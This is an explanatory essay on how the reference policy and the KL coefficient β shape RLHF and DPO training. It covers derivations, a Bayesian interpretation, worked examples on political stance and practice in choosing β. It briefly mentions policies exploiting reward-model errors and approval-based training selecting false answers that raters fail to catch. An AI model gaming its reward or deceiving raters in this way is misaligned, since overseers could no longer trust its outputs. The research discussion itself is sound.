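# Choosing the Reference Policy and KL Strength in AI Alignment: Priors, Values and Expert Elicitation

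## How preference training uses a reference policy

In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards responses that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer. This stage usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers estimate a numerical reward from people's comparisons of responses and train the model to produce responses with higher reward. Most developers also subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's behaviour departs from that of a fixed model, the reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before preference training. A coefficient written β, the KL strength, sets the weight of the penalty.

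The preference data do not determine which model should serve as the reference or how large β should be. Developers often follow an earlier recipe, or try several values of β and keep the one that scores best. It is less clear what these choices express. They may reflect a belief about what good behaviour looks like, or a judgment about which errors matter most.

### Same preferences, different systems

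In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two seven-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 instructions, each with a better and a worse response as scored by GPT-4. At the same penalty strength, β = 0.005, a model from the Mistral family scored better than it had before training, while the output of Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2, degenerated. Weaker penalties also tended to lengthen the answers. At β = 0.01, the Mistral model's best setting, its answers were about three-quarters longer than before training.

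Developers normally use the starting model as the reference, so comparing two starting models also changes the reference. Liu and colleagues also held the starting model fixed and swapped only the reference. At its best β, the Mistral model scored 16.25 on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction-following, when it served as its own reference. Using a later Mistral model as the reference raised the score to 20.25, but using a far stronger Llama 3 model gave only 15.37.

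These differences can extend to politics. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned the same Llama 3 base model on two popular datasets designed mainly to teach models to follow instructions, then used GPT-4o to classify its answers on contested topics as supportive, neutral or opposed. On immigration, WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 0.15. Later training on UltraFeedback, where the preferred and rejected responses seldom differ in stance, lowered the neutral share on immigration by only 0.10 to 0.17, depending on the algorithm. If two developers used the WildChat and Alpaca models as their references, their final models would therefore probably keep much of this difference, whatever preference data they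 shared.

Bhatia and colleagues then built preference pairs whose responses did differ in stance. When they trained on these pairs with a reward model and a KL penalty, the model's stances stayed close to the reference policy's if β was large and moved further away if it was smaller.

### Policies, comparisons and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y gives the probability of the whole response:

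π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A policy, written π, is a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. There are too many possible responses to list the whole distribution, but a developer can sample from it and compute the probability of any particular response. Preference training needs little more than these two operations.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a dataset of prompts and good answers to raise the probability of those answers. The resulting model usually becomes the reference policy, π_ref, although Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning can also be used.

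People often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one. Asking them for scores works less well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings, so they were asked to pick the best of four continuations instead. Preference data now usually consists of a prompt and a pair of responses, the preferred y_w and the rejected y_l.

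The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that each response has a reward r(x, y) and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, an advantage of one unit gives 73%, and an advantage of two gives 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale.

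A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Developers typically build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, then fit it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In symbols, they minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The choices can be noisy. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices about sentiment and summaries, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of the sentiment choices and 46% of the summaries. A single Bradley–Terry reward cannot distinguish one person's inconsistency from a consistent disagreement between two people, because both move the preference probability closer to one half.

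### The penalised objective

With a reward model in hand, developers look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from π. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a single prompt its definition is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

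where the sum runs over all responses. The logarithm compares the new probability of a response with its old one, and the sum weights each comparison by the new probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a prompt about immigration has only three possible responses, and training moves probability from the neutral response to the supportive one.

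| Response | π_ref | π | log(π / π_ref) | π × log(π / π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.560 | −0.224 |
| Supportive | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.916 | 0.458 |
| Opposed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column sums to 0.234 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.208, so the order matters. Preference training averages over the new policy's responses, so the penalty is large where the new policy gives substantial probability to responses that are rare under the reference.

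Now let the supportive response have a reward of 1 and the other two a reward of 0. The shift raises the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50, a gain of 0.30. At β = 1 the KL penalty is 0.234, so the shift is worth making. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.469, so staying with the reference is better, even though the preferences are the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that β "prices movement away from the reference distribution".

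Developers cannot sum over every response in real training, so they sample responses from the policy and average the difference between log π and log π_ref. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward comes at the end of a response and the penalty is spread across its tokens. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy, and the cycle repeats.

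### From the objective to direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution of the penalised problem, the target policy:

π_target(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that this policy is the optimum, substitute it into the objective for a single prompt, which becomes

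β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π_target)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is at its minimum, zero, only when π equals π_target. In the invented example with β = 1, the target policy gives the neutral response a probability of 0.52, the supportive one 0.40 and the opposed one 0.07.

Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

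r(x, y) = β log [π_target(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses and is very expensive to estimate. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice written entirely in terms of two policies. Putting the policy in training, π, in the place of π_target and making the recorded choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

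L = −E log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The reference policy is in both denominators, so the loss depends on how much each response's probability has changed from the reference. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, even if the preferred response remains less probable. Liu and colleagues found that after DPO at β = 0.1, the reward implied by the Mistral model ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, but the model gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 49.5%. With β at 0.005, that share rose to 70%.

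The KL strength β multiplies both log ratios. To represent an 80% preference for one response over another, the two log ratios must differ by 1.39/β, which is 1.39 nats at β = 1 and 13.9 nats at β = 0.1. In theory, a smaller β therefore means a larger departure from the reference for the same recorded preference. In actual training runs, β also changes the effective step size. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that, as a result, the distance the policy moves from the reference at a fixed learning rate first rises with β and then falls.

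DPO and PPO share an optimum in theory but can produce different models in practice. Bhatia and colleagues trained the WildChat model with both methods on pairs that favoured supportive answers. On immigration, PPO left the probability of support unchanged, while DPO raised it by 0.53. But the DPO runs used a learning rate twenty times higher, so the difference can't be attributed to the method alone.

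### Where the penalty came from and who uses it now

The idea of maximising reward while staying close to a given policy comes from KL control, a branch of control theory. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to neural networks that generate melodies and drug-like molecules. Melodies from a network trained only to predict the next note tended to wander. Rules of music theory could reward better structure, but they do not capture everything that makes a tune pleasing. *Sequence Tutor* therefore keeps a fixed copy of the trained network, called a prior policy, and penalises divergence from it. Its objective divides the reward by a constant instead of multiplying the penalty by one, and that constant is equivalent to β.

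Ziegler and colleagues brought the KL penalty to language models trained on human preferences, using a version of GPT-2. They wanted it to preserve variety in the output and keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In the style tasks, people judged only whether a continuation had the desired style, such as a positive tone, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference policy therefore helped define a good response by supplying criteria that people had not rated.

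Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence. Lambert says in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on regularisation, that practitioners have since gone back to small fixed values of β.

According to Lambert's book, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include a KL penalty. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of open Arabic-centric models, describes a typical case. The developers used DPO and say that the reference is typically the fine-tuned model. They chose β = 0.1 in the same search as the learning rate and batch size.

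The penalty is less common where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, coding and tool use. *GLM-5* (2026) gives an objective for training agents that has no term for divergence from a reference policy. Lambert reports in a lecture that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were also trained without the penalty. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the developers set β to zero. Lambert's explanation is that checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model. If that is right, the choice of reference matters most where the reward depends on human judgment.

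### Some Bayesian vocabulary

Bayesian statistics treats learning as revising probabilities. A prior is a probability distribution over the possibilities before seeing some evidence. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence under each possibility. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the evidence. If the prior odds of A to B are 1 to 4, and the evidence is three times as probable under A as under B, the posterior odds are 3 to 4.

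The target policy has the same form as a Bayesian posterior, with π_ref in place of the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that this is the right way to understand the penalty. When there is too little data to supply a prior, statisticians may use elicitation, which turns an expert's judgment into probabilities, for instance by asking an engineer how likely a valve is to fail within ten years.

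## The reference policy as a prior

A developer who uses the reference policy to keep training stable only needs to know whether it works, but one who treats it as a prior should be able to say what belief it expresses and why anyone should hold that belief. Korbak and colleagues argue for the Bayesian reading. Their mathematics is sound and shows how much of the reference policy survives in the ideal trained model, but it is harder to say whether "prior" is the right word for it.

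### Deriving the target policy

For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Both sums weight their terms by π(y), so they can merge once the reward is also a logarithm. Because r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β),

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the expression under π(y) is not a probability distribution. Its values add up to

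Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

which is the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference policy. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

π_target(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting Z × π_target(y) back into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π_target)

As before, only the divergence depends on π, so the best policy is π_target, with a score of β log Z. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity for any penalty weight and adds the condition that Z is finite, which always holds if the rewards have an upper limit.

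Developers start with a penalty for distance from the reference, but what training actually reduces is distance from the target.

### An example with tied rewards

Suppose the reference policy in the invented immigration example stays the same, but the rewards change. Raters now prefer any answer that takes a position to one that does not, and have no preference between the positions. The neutral response has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 2.

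| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × exp(reward) | π_target at β = 1 | π_target at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 | 1 | 1.90 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Supportive | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Opposed | 0.10 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

At β = 1, the fourth column adds up to Z = 4.12, and dividing each entry by Z gives the fifth column. The target policy scores log 4.12, or 1.42. The unchanged reference has no penalty but scores only 1.30, its average reward. Dropping the neutral response and dividing its share 2 to 1 between the others gives the full reward of 2, but the divergence of 1.20 nats reduces the score to 0.80.

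Halving β takes about half of the neutral response's remaining probability. The supportive and opposed responses stay at 2 to 1 in both columns, and the reason is clear from the ratio of any two target probabilities:

π_target(y₁) / π_target(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and β drops out. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that as β approaches zero, the target concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference supports. In the example, the target approaches two-thirds supportive and one-third opposed. With no penalty, every division between those two responses would score the same, so even a tiny β restores the 2 to 1 ratio.

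When two responses earn the same reward, the reference policy alone determines their relative probabilities. Raters who judge only clarity and tone therefore leave the model's political stance to whoever chose the reference policy. This may partly explain why training on UltraFeedback, whose paired responses seldom differ in stance, changed the Llama model's stances only slightly in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues.

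Not every training method has this property. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) studied a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution. At the optimum, the probability ratio between two correct answers is their reference ratio multiplied by a factor that depends on how much the sampled solution raises the probability of each. Common answers tend to resemble the sampled solution, so they can become even more likely relative to rarer ones. In a toy problem with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation collapsed onto the region that the starting policy slightly favoured, whatever the KL strength. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, kept both regions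 at every positive β.

The tie result describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained a small language model to find paths through graphs with several equally correct routes. GRPO with a KL penalty still produced relatively little variety, because reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer. A model might therefore end up less evenly balanced after training than the reference was.

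### Training as approximate Bayesian inference

To turn the target policy into a posterior, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 stands for optimality. They set its probability for a given text to exp(r(y)), which requires rewards of zero or below. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, so exp(r(y)) is that probability. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of texts on the assumption that they are inoffensive:

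P(y | O = 1) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) / P(O = 1)

This is the target policy at β = 1, with P(O = 1) as Z.

Nobody can compute this distribution over every possible text. Variational inference is a standard way round such problems: choose a family of distributions that is easy to work with and search it for the member closest to the posterior. Here the family consists of all the policies that the neural network can represent. The derivation starts from the overall probability of O = 1 and multiplies and divides each term by π(y):

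log P(O = 1) = log Σ π(y) [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) / π(y)]

The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. So

log P(O = 1) ≥ Σ π(y) log [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) / π(y)] = E[r(y)] − KL(π, π_ref)

The right-hand side is the penalised objective with β = 1, which statisticians call an evidence lower bound. The gap between the two sides is KL(π, π_target), so raising the objective also brings the policy closer to the posterior.

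Dividing the rewards by β extends the argument to other values of β, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for any β. If some rewards are above zero, a constant can be subtracted from all of them, which changes Z but not the target. Subtracting 2 in the immigration example gives rewards of −1, 0 and 0, and so acceptance probabilities of 0.37, 1 and 1. If we draw 1,000 responses from the reference and keep each with the corresponding probability, about 258 of the 700 neutral responses remain, along with all 200 supportive and 100 opposed ones. The remaining 558 are 46% neutral, 36% supportive and 18% opposed, the same shares as in the target policy. This procedure, called rejection sampling, reaches the target without any training. Korbak and colleagues see training and filtering as two ways of approximating the same posterior.

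They value the Bayesian view largely because it separates the target from the method of reaching it. A developer can fail by writing down a target that misstates what people want, or by training a model that misses a good target. π_ref and β are part of the target's definition. A developer who picks them by benchmark score alone can't easily tell the two failures apart, since a poor setting and poor optimisation both lower the score. In a later comment, Korbak said that researchers rarely treat the target as something they could write down and analyse.

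### Where the comparison with a prior breaks down

An ordinary prior expresses degrees of belief in hypotheses, only one of which is true. The engineer's probability, for example, is a degree of belief that the valve will fail within ten years. A reference policy instead gives the probability of producing each response, and several responses to the same prompt can be good. The 0.46 in the example means that the model will be neutral in 46% of its answers, not that neutrality has a 46% chance of being correct. Someone who held beliefs of 46%, 36% and 18% about which of three answers was correct, and could give only one, would normally give the first every time.

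The reward term is also an odd likelihood, because nobody observes O = 1. Korbak and colleagues describe the evidence as the assumption that the model is optimal. The recorded comparisons are real observations, and the Bradley–Terry model gives them a likelihood, but that likelihood measures how well a reward function fits the choices and does not directly assign evidence to responses.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and the target a Gibbs posterior, the result of a generalised Bayesian update in which a score can replace the log-likelihood. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) applies a stricter test, requiring the updated policy to be an exact posterior under a single joint probability distribution. If rewards have an upper limit, the variable O can always be used to construct such a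 distribution, but this gives no independent reason to think that exp(r/β) is the probability of anything. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, β = 1 amounts to conditioning on inoffensiveness, while β = 0.5 squares each probability, as though the text had to pass the same check twice. Rewards fitted to comparisons don't inherently have such a meaning, and even their zero point is arbitrary.

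The practical difference is greatest when developers collect more data. With the earlier prior odds of 1 to 4, five independent observations, each three times as probable under A as under B, bring the posterior odds to 243 to 4. Two people with quite different priors would soon agree. More preference comparisons make the estimated rewards more accurate, but they don't increase them without limit. After ten million comparisons, the rewards in the immigration example would still differ by one, and at β = 1 the neutral response would still have a probability of 0.46. The same holds for the optimum of DPO. Extra data can establish more firmly that 80% of people prefer one response, but the change in log ratios needed to represent that preference remains 1.39/β.

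Developers could make the reference policy's influence fade by lowering β as the number of comparisons grew, but the standard objective contains no such rule. Even then, the ratio of supportive to opposed responses would stay at 2 to 1. A prior over possible reward functions would behave much more like an ordinary prior, because the comparisons are direct evidence about the reward. The usual reassurance that enough data will correct a poor prior therefore does not apply to a reference policy, since more of the same ratings will not correct an error about something raters do not judge.

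Nor does the mathematics keep belief and preference apart. Expanding the logarithm in the objective gives

J(π) = E[r(y) + β log π_ref(y)] + β × entropy(π)

where entropy measures how spread out the policy is. The reference therefore has the same effect as a bonus for responses that it makes probable. At β = 1, a reference that gave all three responses equal probability, with rewards of 0.64, 0.39 and −0.30, would produce the same target as before. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses this flexibility to work backwards from a desired distribution, with a reward that is positive where the reference gives a response too little probability and negative where it gives too much. Someone who saw only the final policy could not tell whether its leaning towards support came from a belief about good answers, recorded in the reference, or from a preference recorded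 in the reward.

### Prediction, belief or stabiliser

Researchers who call the reference policy a prior may mean different things. The prior can be a prediction of what people write, which suits a pretrained model because it learned by predicting text. Anyone can test this prediction by checking the model's probabilities against new text. After supervised fine-tuning, the model is better described as predicting what the demonstration writers would say. Either prediction can be accurate and still be a bad guide to behaviour. In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) points out that internet text contains insults, private information and falsehoods, which a model trained to imitate it may reproduce.

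Treating the same probabilities as a belief about good behaviour requires the further premise that what people write is a fair guide to what an assistant should say. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, Korbak suggested that web text may already be roughly aligned with human preferences and need only a small adjustment. If so, the reward model would need to be accurate only on text similar to web text. The premise is more plausible for a reference that developers have fine-tuned on carefully chosen answers than for one that has only been pretrained. Even so, good demonstrations on most subjects do not guarantee sensible probabilities on the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the reference as encoding a "distributional prior over reasonable responses", but the step from probable to reasonable needs an argument.

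The reference policy may also serve only to stabilise training. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls it a trust region as well as a language prior. A trust region limits how far an optimiser can move from a known point, so that training does not collapse onto a few responses that exploit errors in the reward model. Someone who uses the reference this way need not approve of its responses, and can replace it with the current model whenever training is going well.

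Suppose a developer trains the immigration model to its optimum at β = 1, makes the result the new reference, and trains again with the same rewards and β. The two exponential factors multiply, so the final policy is the one that a single round at β = 0.5 would have given. The probability of the neutral response falls from 0.46 to 0.24. This is not a problem if the penalty is only meant to limit how far the policy moves in each round. But if the original reference represented a belief, the second round has counted the same evidence twice.

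Recent agent training tends to use regularisation for stability. According to Lambert, regularisation is returning as tool use spreads, but it now limits drift from the policy that generated the training samples rather than from a fixed reference. That policy changes during training, so it would be hard to describe as a lasting belief about good behaviour.

Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they swapped the reference model. A later Mistral model improved performance, as one would expect if a better model carried better information about good answers. But Llama 3 slightly reduced it, which suggests that a reference also has to be compatible with the model in training.

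The starting model can still influence the policy when the KL penalty is removed. Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that developers rarely train to convergence, so the policy usually stays fairly close to where it began. Korbak similarly regards early stopping and PPO's limits on each update as implicit KL penalties. On this view, a developer who sets β to zero may still be using a prior, whose strength depends on when training stops.

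### Is closeness to web text worth anything in itself?

Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is more than useful, because maximising reward alone is a flawed objective. The optimal policy under that objective gives all its probability to the highest-scoring text, or divides it among several that tie. They call this distribution collapse, and say that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, one would not want a model to generate only the best text.

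One of their reasons is that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty. Another is that a language model's most likely output is often poor. The second reason only weakly supports their case, since the most likely text can be quite different from the text with the highest reward. They also concede that in translation or summarisation one might care only about the best output.

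They also argue that reinforcement learning without a divergence term tends to degenerate, while some methods that minimise divergence from a target work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that the standard recipe succeeds because of the divergence term. That was a reasonable inference in 2022, but developers have since trained strong reasoning models and agents on checkable rewards with no such penalty, so reinforcement learning without the term does not always degenerate.

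In the Alignment Forum discussion, Korbak quotes and answers the objection that staying close to the original distribution is a hack, and that developers should instead describe more accurately what they care about and optimise that. There is a good case for this objection. A user who asks for the product of two numbers gains nothing from a model that sometimes gives a less likely answer. A user who asks for ten story ideas does want variety, but web text is an indirect way to get it. A reward could instead score the whole set by how much the ideas differ. Graph experiments by Nicolicioiu and colleagues offer some support, since GRPO found a wider range of routes when each attempt also earned a reward for using different parts of the graph from the other attempts. People who take this view can still use a KL penalty as a shortcut, for instance to preserve exploration or to stop the policy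 from changing faster than the reward model can keep up.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) take a quite different position in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, where faithfulness to the original distribution is part of the safety case. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor of the world as seen through the process that collected its training data. Given a prompt, the model predicts what text would be likely to follow if those words appeared in the world. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can be another way to obtain such a conditional prediction. Hubinger and colleagues believe that careful conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models, partly because prediction is a simple goal for a model to learn. If that is right, a policy that no longer matches any conditional of the original predictor has lost the property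 that was supposed to make it safe, and adding a reward for diversity would not restore it.

Their own reservations weaken the case for applying this to preference training. They are unsure whether prediction is the best framework for models trained with RLHF. They also stress that one can condition a predictor only on observations, such as a camera image of a diamond in a vault, not on the fact that the diamond is there. The same problem would arise with human ratings, because conditioning on approval also selects for false answers that raters fail to catch.

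Korbak answered the objection in two ways. First, a perfect reward model may be unrealistic, and a good Bayesian should not blindly trust an imperfect one. This is a strong reason to keep some prior, though it doesn't show that web text is the right one. Second, when a reader asked about models that search the web or talk with people during training, Korbak thought the disagreement was mostly philosophical and depended on whether one wants a decision-maker acting in the world or a model of a distribution over texts. Closeness to human text might be useful only as a means for a decision-maker, but it might have value in itself for a conversational system that serves as a store of knowledge and common sense.

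That distinction explains much of the dispute, but the same modern system may face both kinds of task. It may repair a program, where one working solution is enough, and then answer a question about immigration, where the reward may not settle the balance between several acceptable answers. For the repair, the objection seems right, because testing the program captures the aim better than measuring its resemblance to earlier text. For the immigration answer, the advice that developers should put what they care about into the reward is sound, but someone has to decide what the balance should be, and the reference supplies one until they do.

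### Limited guidance on settings

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers only limited guidance on hyperparameters, the settings such as β that developers fix outside the learning process. They also say they cannot yet explain why, in earlier RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

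The formula for the target policy partly explains this pattern. For small departures from the reference, it implies that the gain in average reward is about σ√(2 KL), where σ is the standard deviation of rewards among the reference's responses. In the immigration example at β = 1, the approximation gives a gain of 0.23, and the exact figure is 0.24. The formula does not explain why the pattern should persist throughout a real training run, where the policy has not reached its optimum. It also does not determine how far along the curve a developer should go. The developer has to supply the scale by choosing β, whereas an ordinary likelihood gets its scale from an account of how the data arose.

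## What the KL strength expresses

The reference policy sets the starting odds between any two responses, and the KL strength β sets how strong a preference must be to change those odds by a given amount. At the exact optimum, a reward difference of β multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by e, or about 2.7.

### β as an exchange rate

Suppose the reference policy makes response B k times as probable as response A. The target policy multiplies the odds of A to B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β), so the two responses become equally probable when

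r(A) − r(B) = β ln k

If the reference odds are 9 to 1 against A, A needs a reward advantage of 2.2 units at β = 1, or 0.22 units at β = 0.1, to become as likely as the alternative. Any larger advantage makes A more likely.

A unit of reward means little by itself, but the Bradley–Terry model connects it to the share of raters who prefer one response. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove that perfect training under either RLHF or DPO gives

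new odds = reference odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the true share of raters who prefer A. Setting the new odds to 1 gives the share needed for parity:

p = k^β / (1 + k^β)

Reading β as a required majority is an inference from the theorem. It is not something researchers have measured in trained models.

| Reference odds against A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
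| 9 to 1 | 90% | 75% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 91% | 61% | 51% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 80% | 53% |

At β = 1, the reference carries as much weight as the raters, so a nine-to-one majority of raters cancels nine-to-one reference odds against their choice. A 60% preference multiplies the reference odds by 1.5 at β = 1, by 58 at β = 0.1 and by about 4 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.01, where the rule is close to simple majority voting.

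### Limits of the conversion

Real training stops well short of this optimum. Chen and colleagues took preference data with known rater shares and calculated how often a perfectly trained model would give the majority's choice the higher probability. For the public model Zephyr-7B-DPO, the median over a range of β values was 99%. The actual model did so for only 42% of pairs, or 54% after an adjustment for length. DPO rarely reversed a ranking that the reference policy had wrong, so training changes the reference odds much less than one would expect from the table.

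The share p is also usually unknown. Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets either use a single rater or publish only the majority's choice. A single recorded choice looks like unanimity, for which the optimal odds are infinite.

The conversion also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Kruzhilov shows that the DPO coefficient is the KL weight divided by the scale of the annotators' noise. If raters choose erratically, an 80% share reflects a larger underlying difference in reward, and the same KL weight corresponds to a smaller DPO coefficient. *MixDPO* (2026) treats preference strength as varying across a population instead of assuming a single scale.

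When a program checks the answers instead of raters, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) explains that GRPO also divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. The gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers is then 2 when half the attempts succeed and 3.3 when one in ten does. The same β therefore constrains the policy less on prompts that the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

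Finally, the odds between long texts are extreme. If response A has 200 tokens and each is on average 0.1 nats less probable than its counterpart in B, the reference odds are about 485 million to 1 in favour of B. For the trained policy to give both responses equal probability, 55% of raters must prefer A at β = 0.01, 88% at β = 0.1, and all but about two in a billion at β = 1. Much of that gap in odds may come from phrasing, which makes it a poor measure of how strongly the reference favours the substance of one answer over another.

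### How developers choose β

The usual KL strength in DPO, 0.1, comes from Rafailov and colleagues, and the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 both used it. In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared it with four smaller values on UltraFeedback. For the AlpacaEval 2 scores below, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 prompts with its own answers. The scores are corrected for GPT-4's preference for long answers.

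| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

The best β was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu, a tenth to a fifth of the usual setting. But halving β from its best value left Tulu worse than before training. Liu and colleagues attribute this sensitivity partly to a small group of tokens whose probabilities changed enormously. The end-of-response token lost the most probability, which helps explain why weaker penalties produced longer answers. The best β also depended on the reference, rising to 1.0 when each model had a stronger reference that suited it.

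These scores may favour a small β, because GPT-4 both rated the training pairs and judged the test. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference policy towards answers that GPT-4 rates highly, which is an advantage on such a benchmark whether or not people would prefer those answers.

Later work mostly continues to look for the value that scores best. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tries seven values between 0.005 and 1.0, a range based on earlier papers, and then tunes the learning rate for the best two. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) selects 0.05 for nursing notes on heart failure because it gave the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The three values tested scored between 13.98 and 14.20, each with a spread of almost 3, so this is weak evidence for any of them. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in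 Small Language Models* (2026), 0.2 worked best for detecting paraphrases, again by a modest margin. Developers who keep 0.1 without testing other values may be anchored to it, or they may want to avoid running more experiments.

The case for a large β is clearest when preferences are unreliable. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) describes a model that judged its own answers to create DPO pairs. At β = 0.1, the trained model solved 5.06% of problems on the first attempt. The best configuration, with β = 5, reached 13.56%, though supervised fine-tuning still did better. The paper suggests that the self-judged pairs were noisy, and may have been close to arbitrary where the judge couldn't tell good answers from bad. If so, a strong penalty would have limited the damage from training on them.

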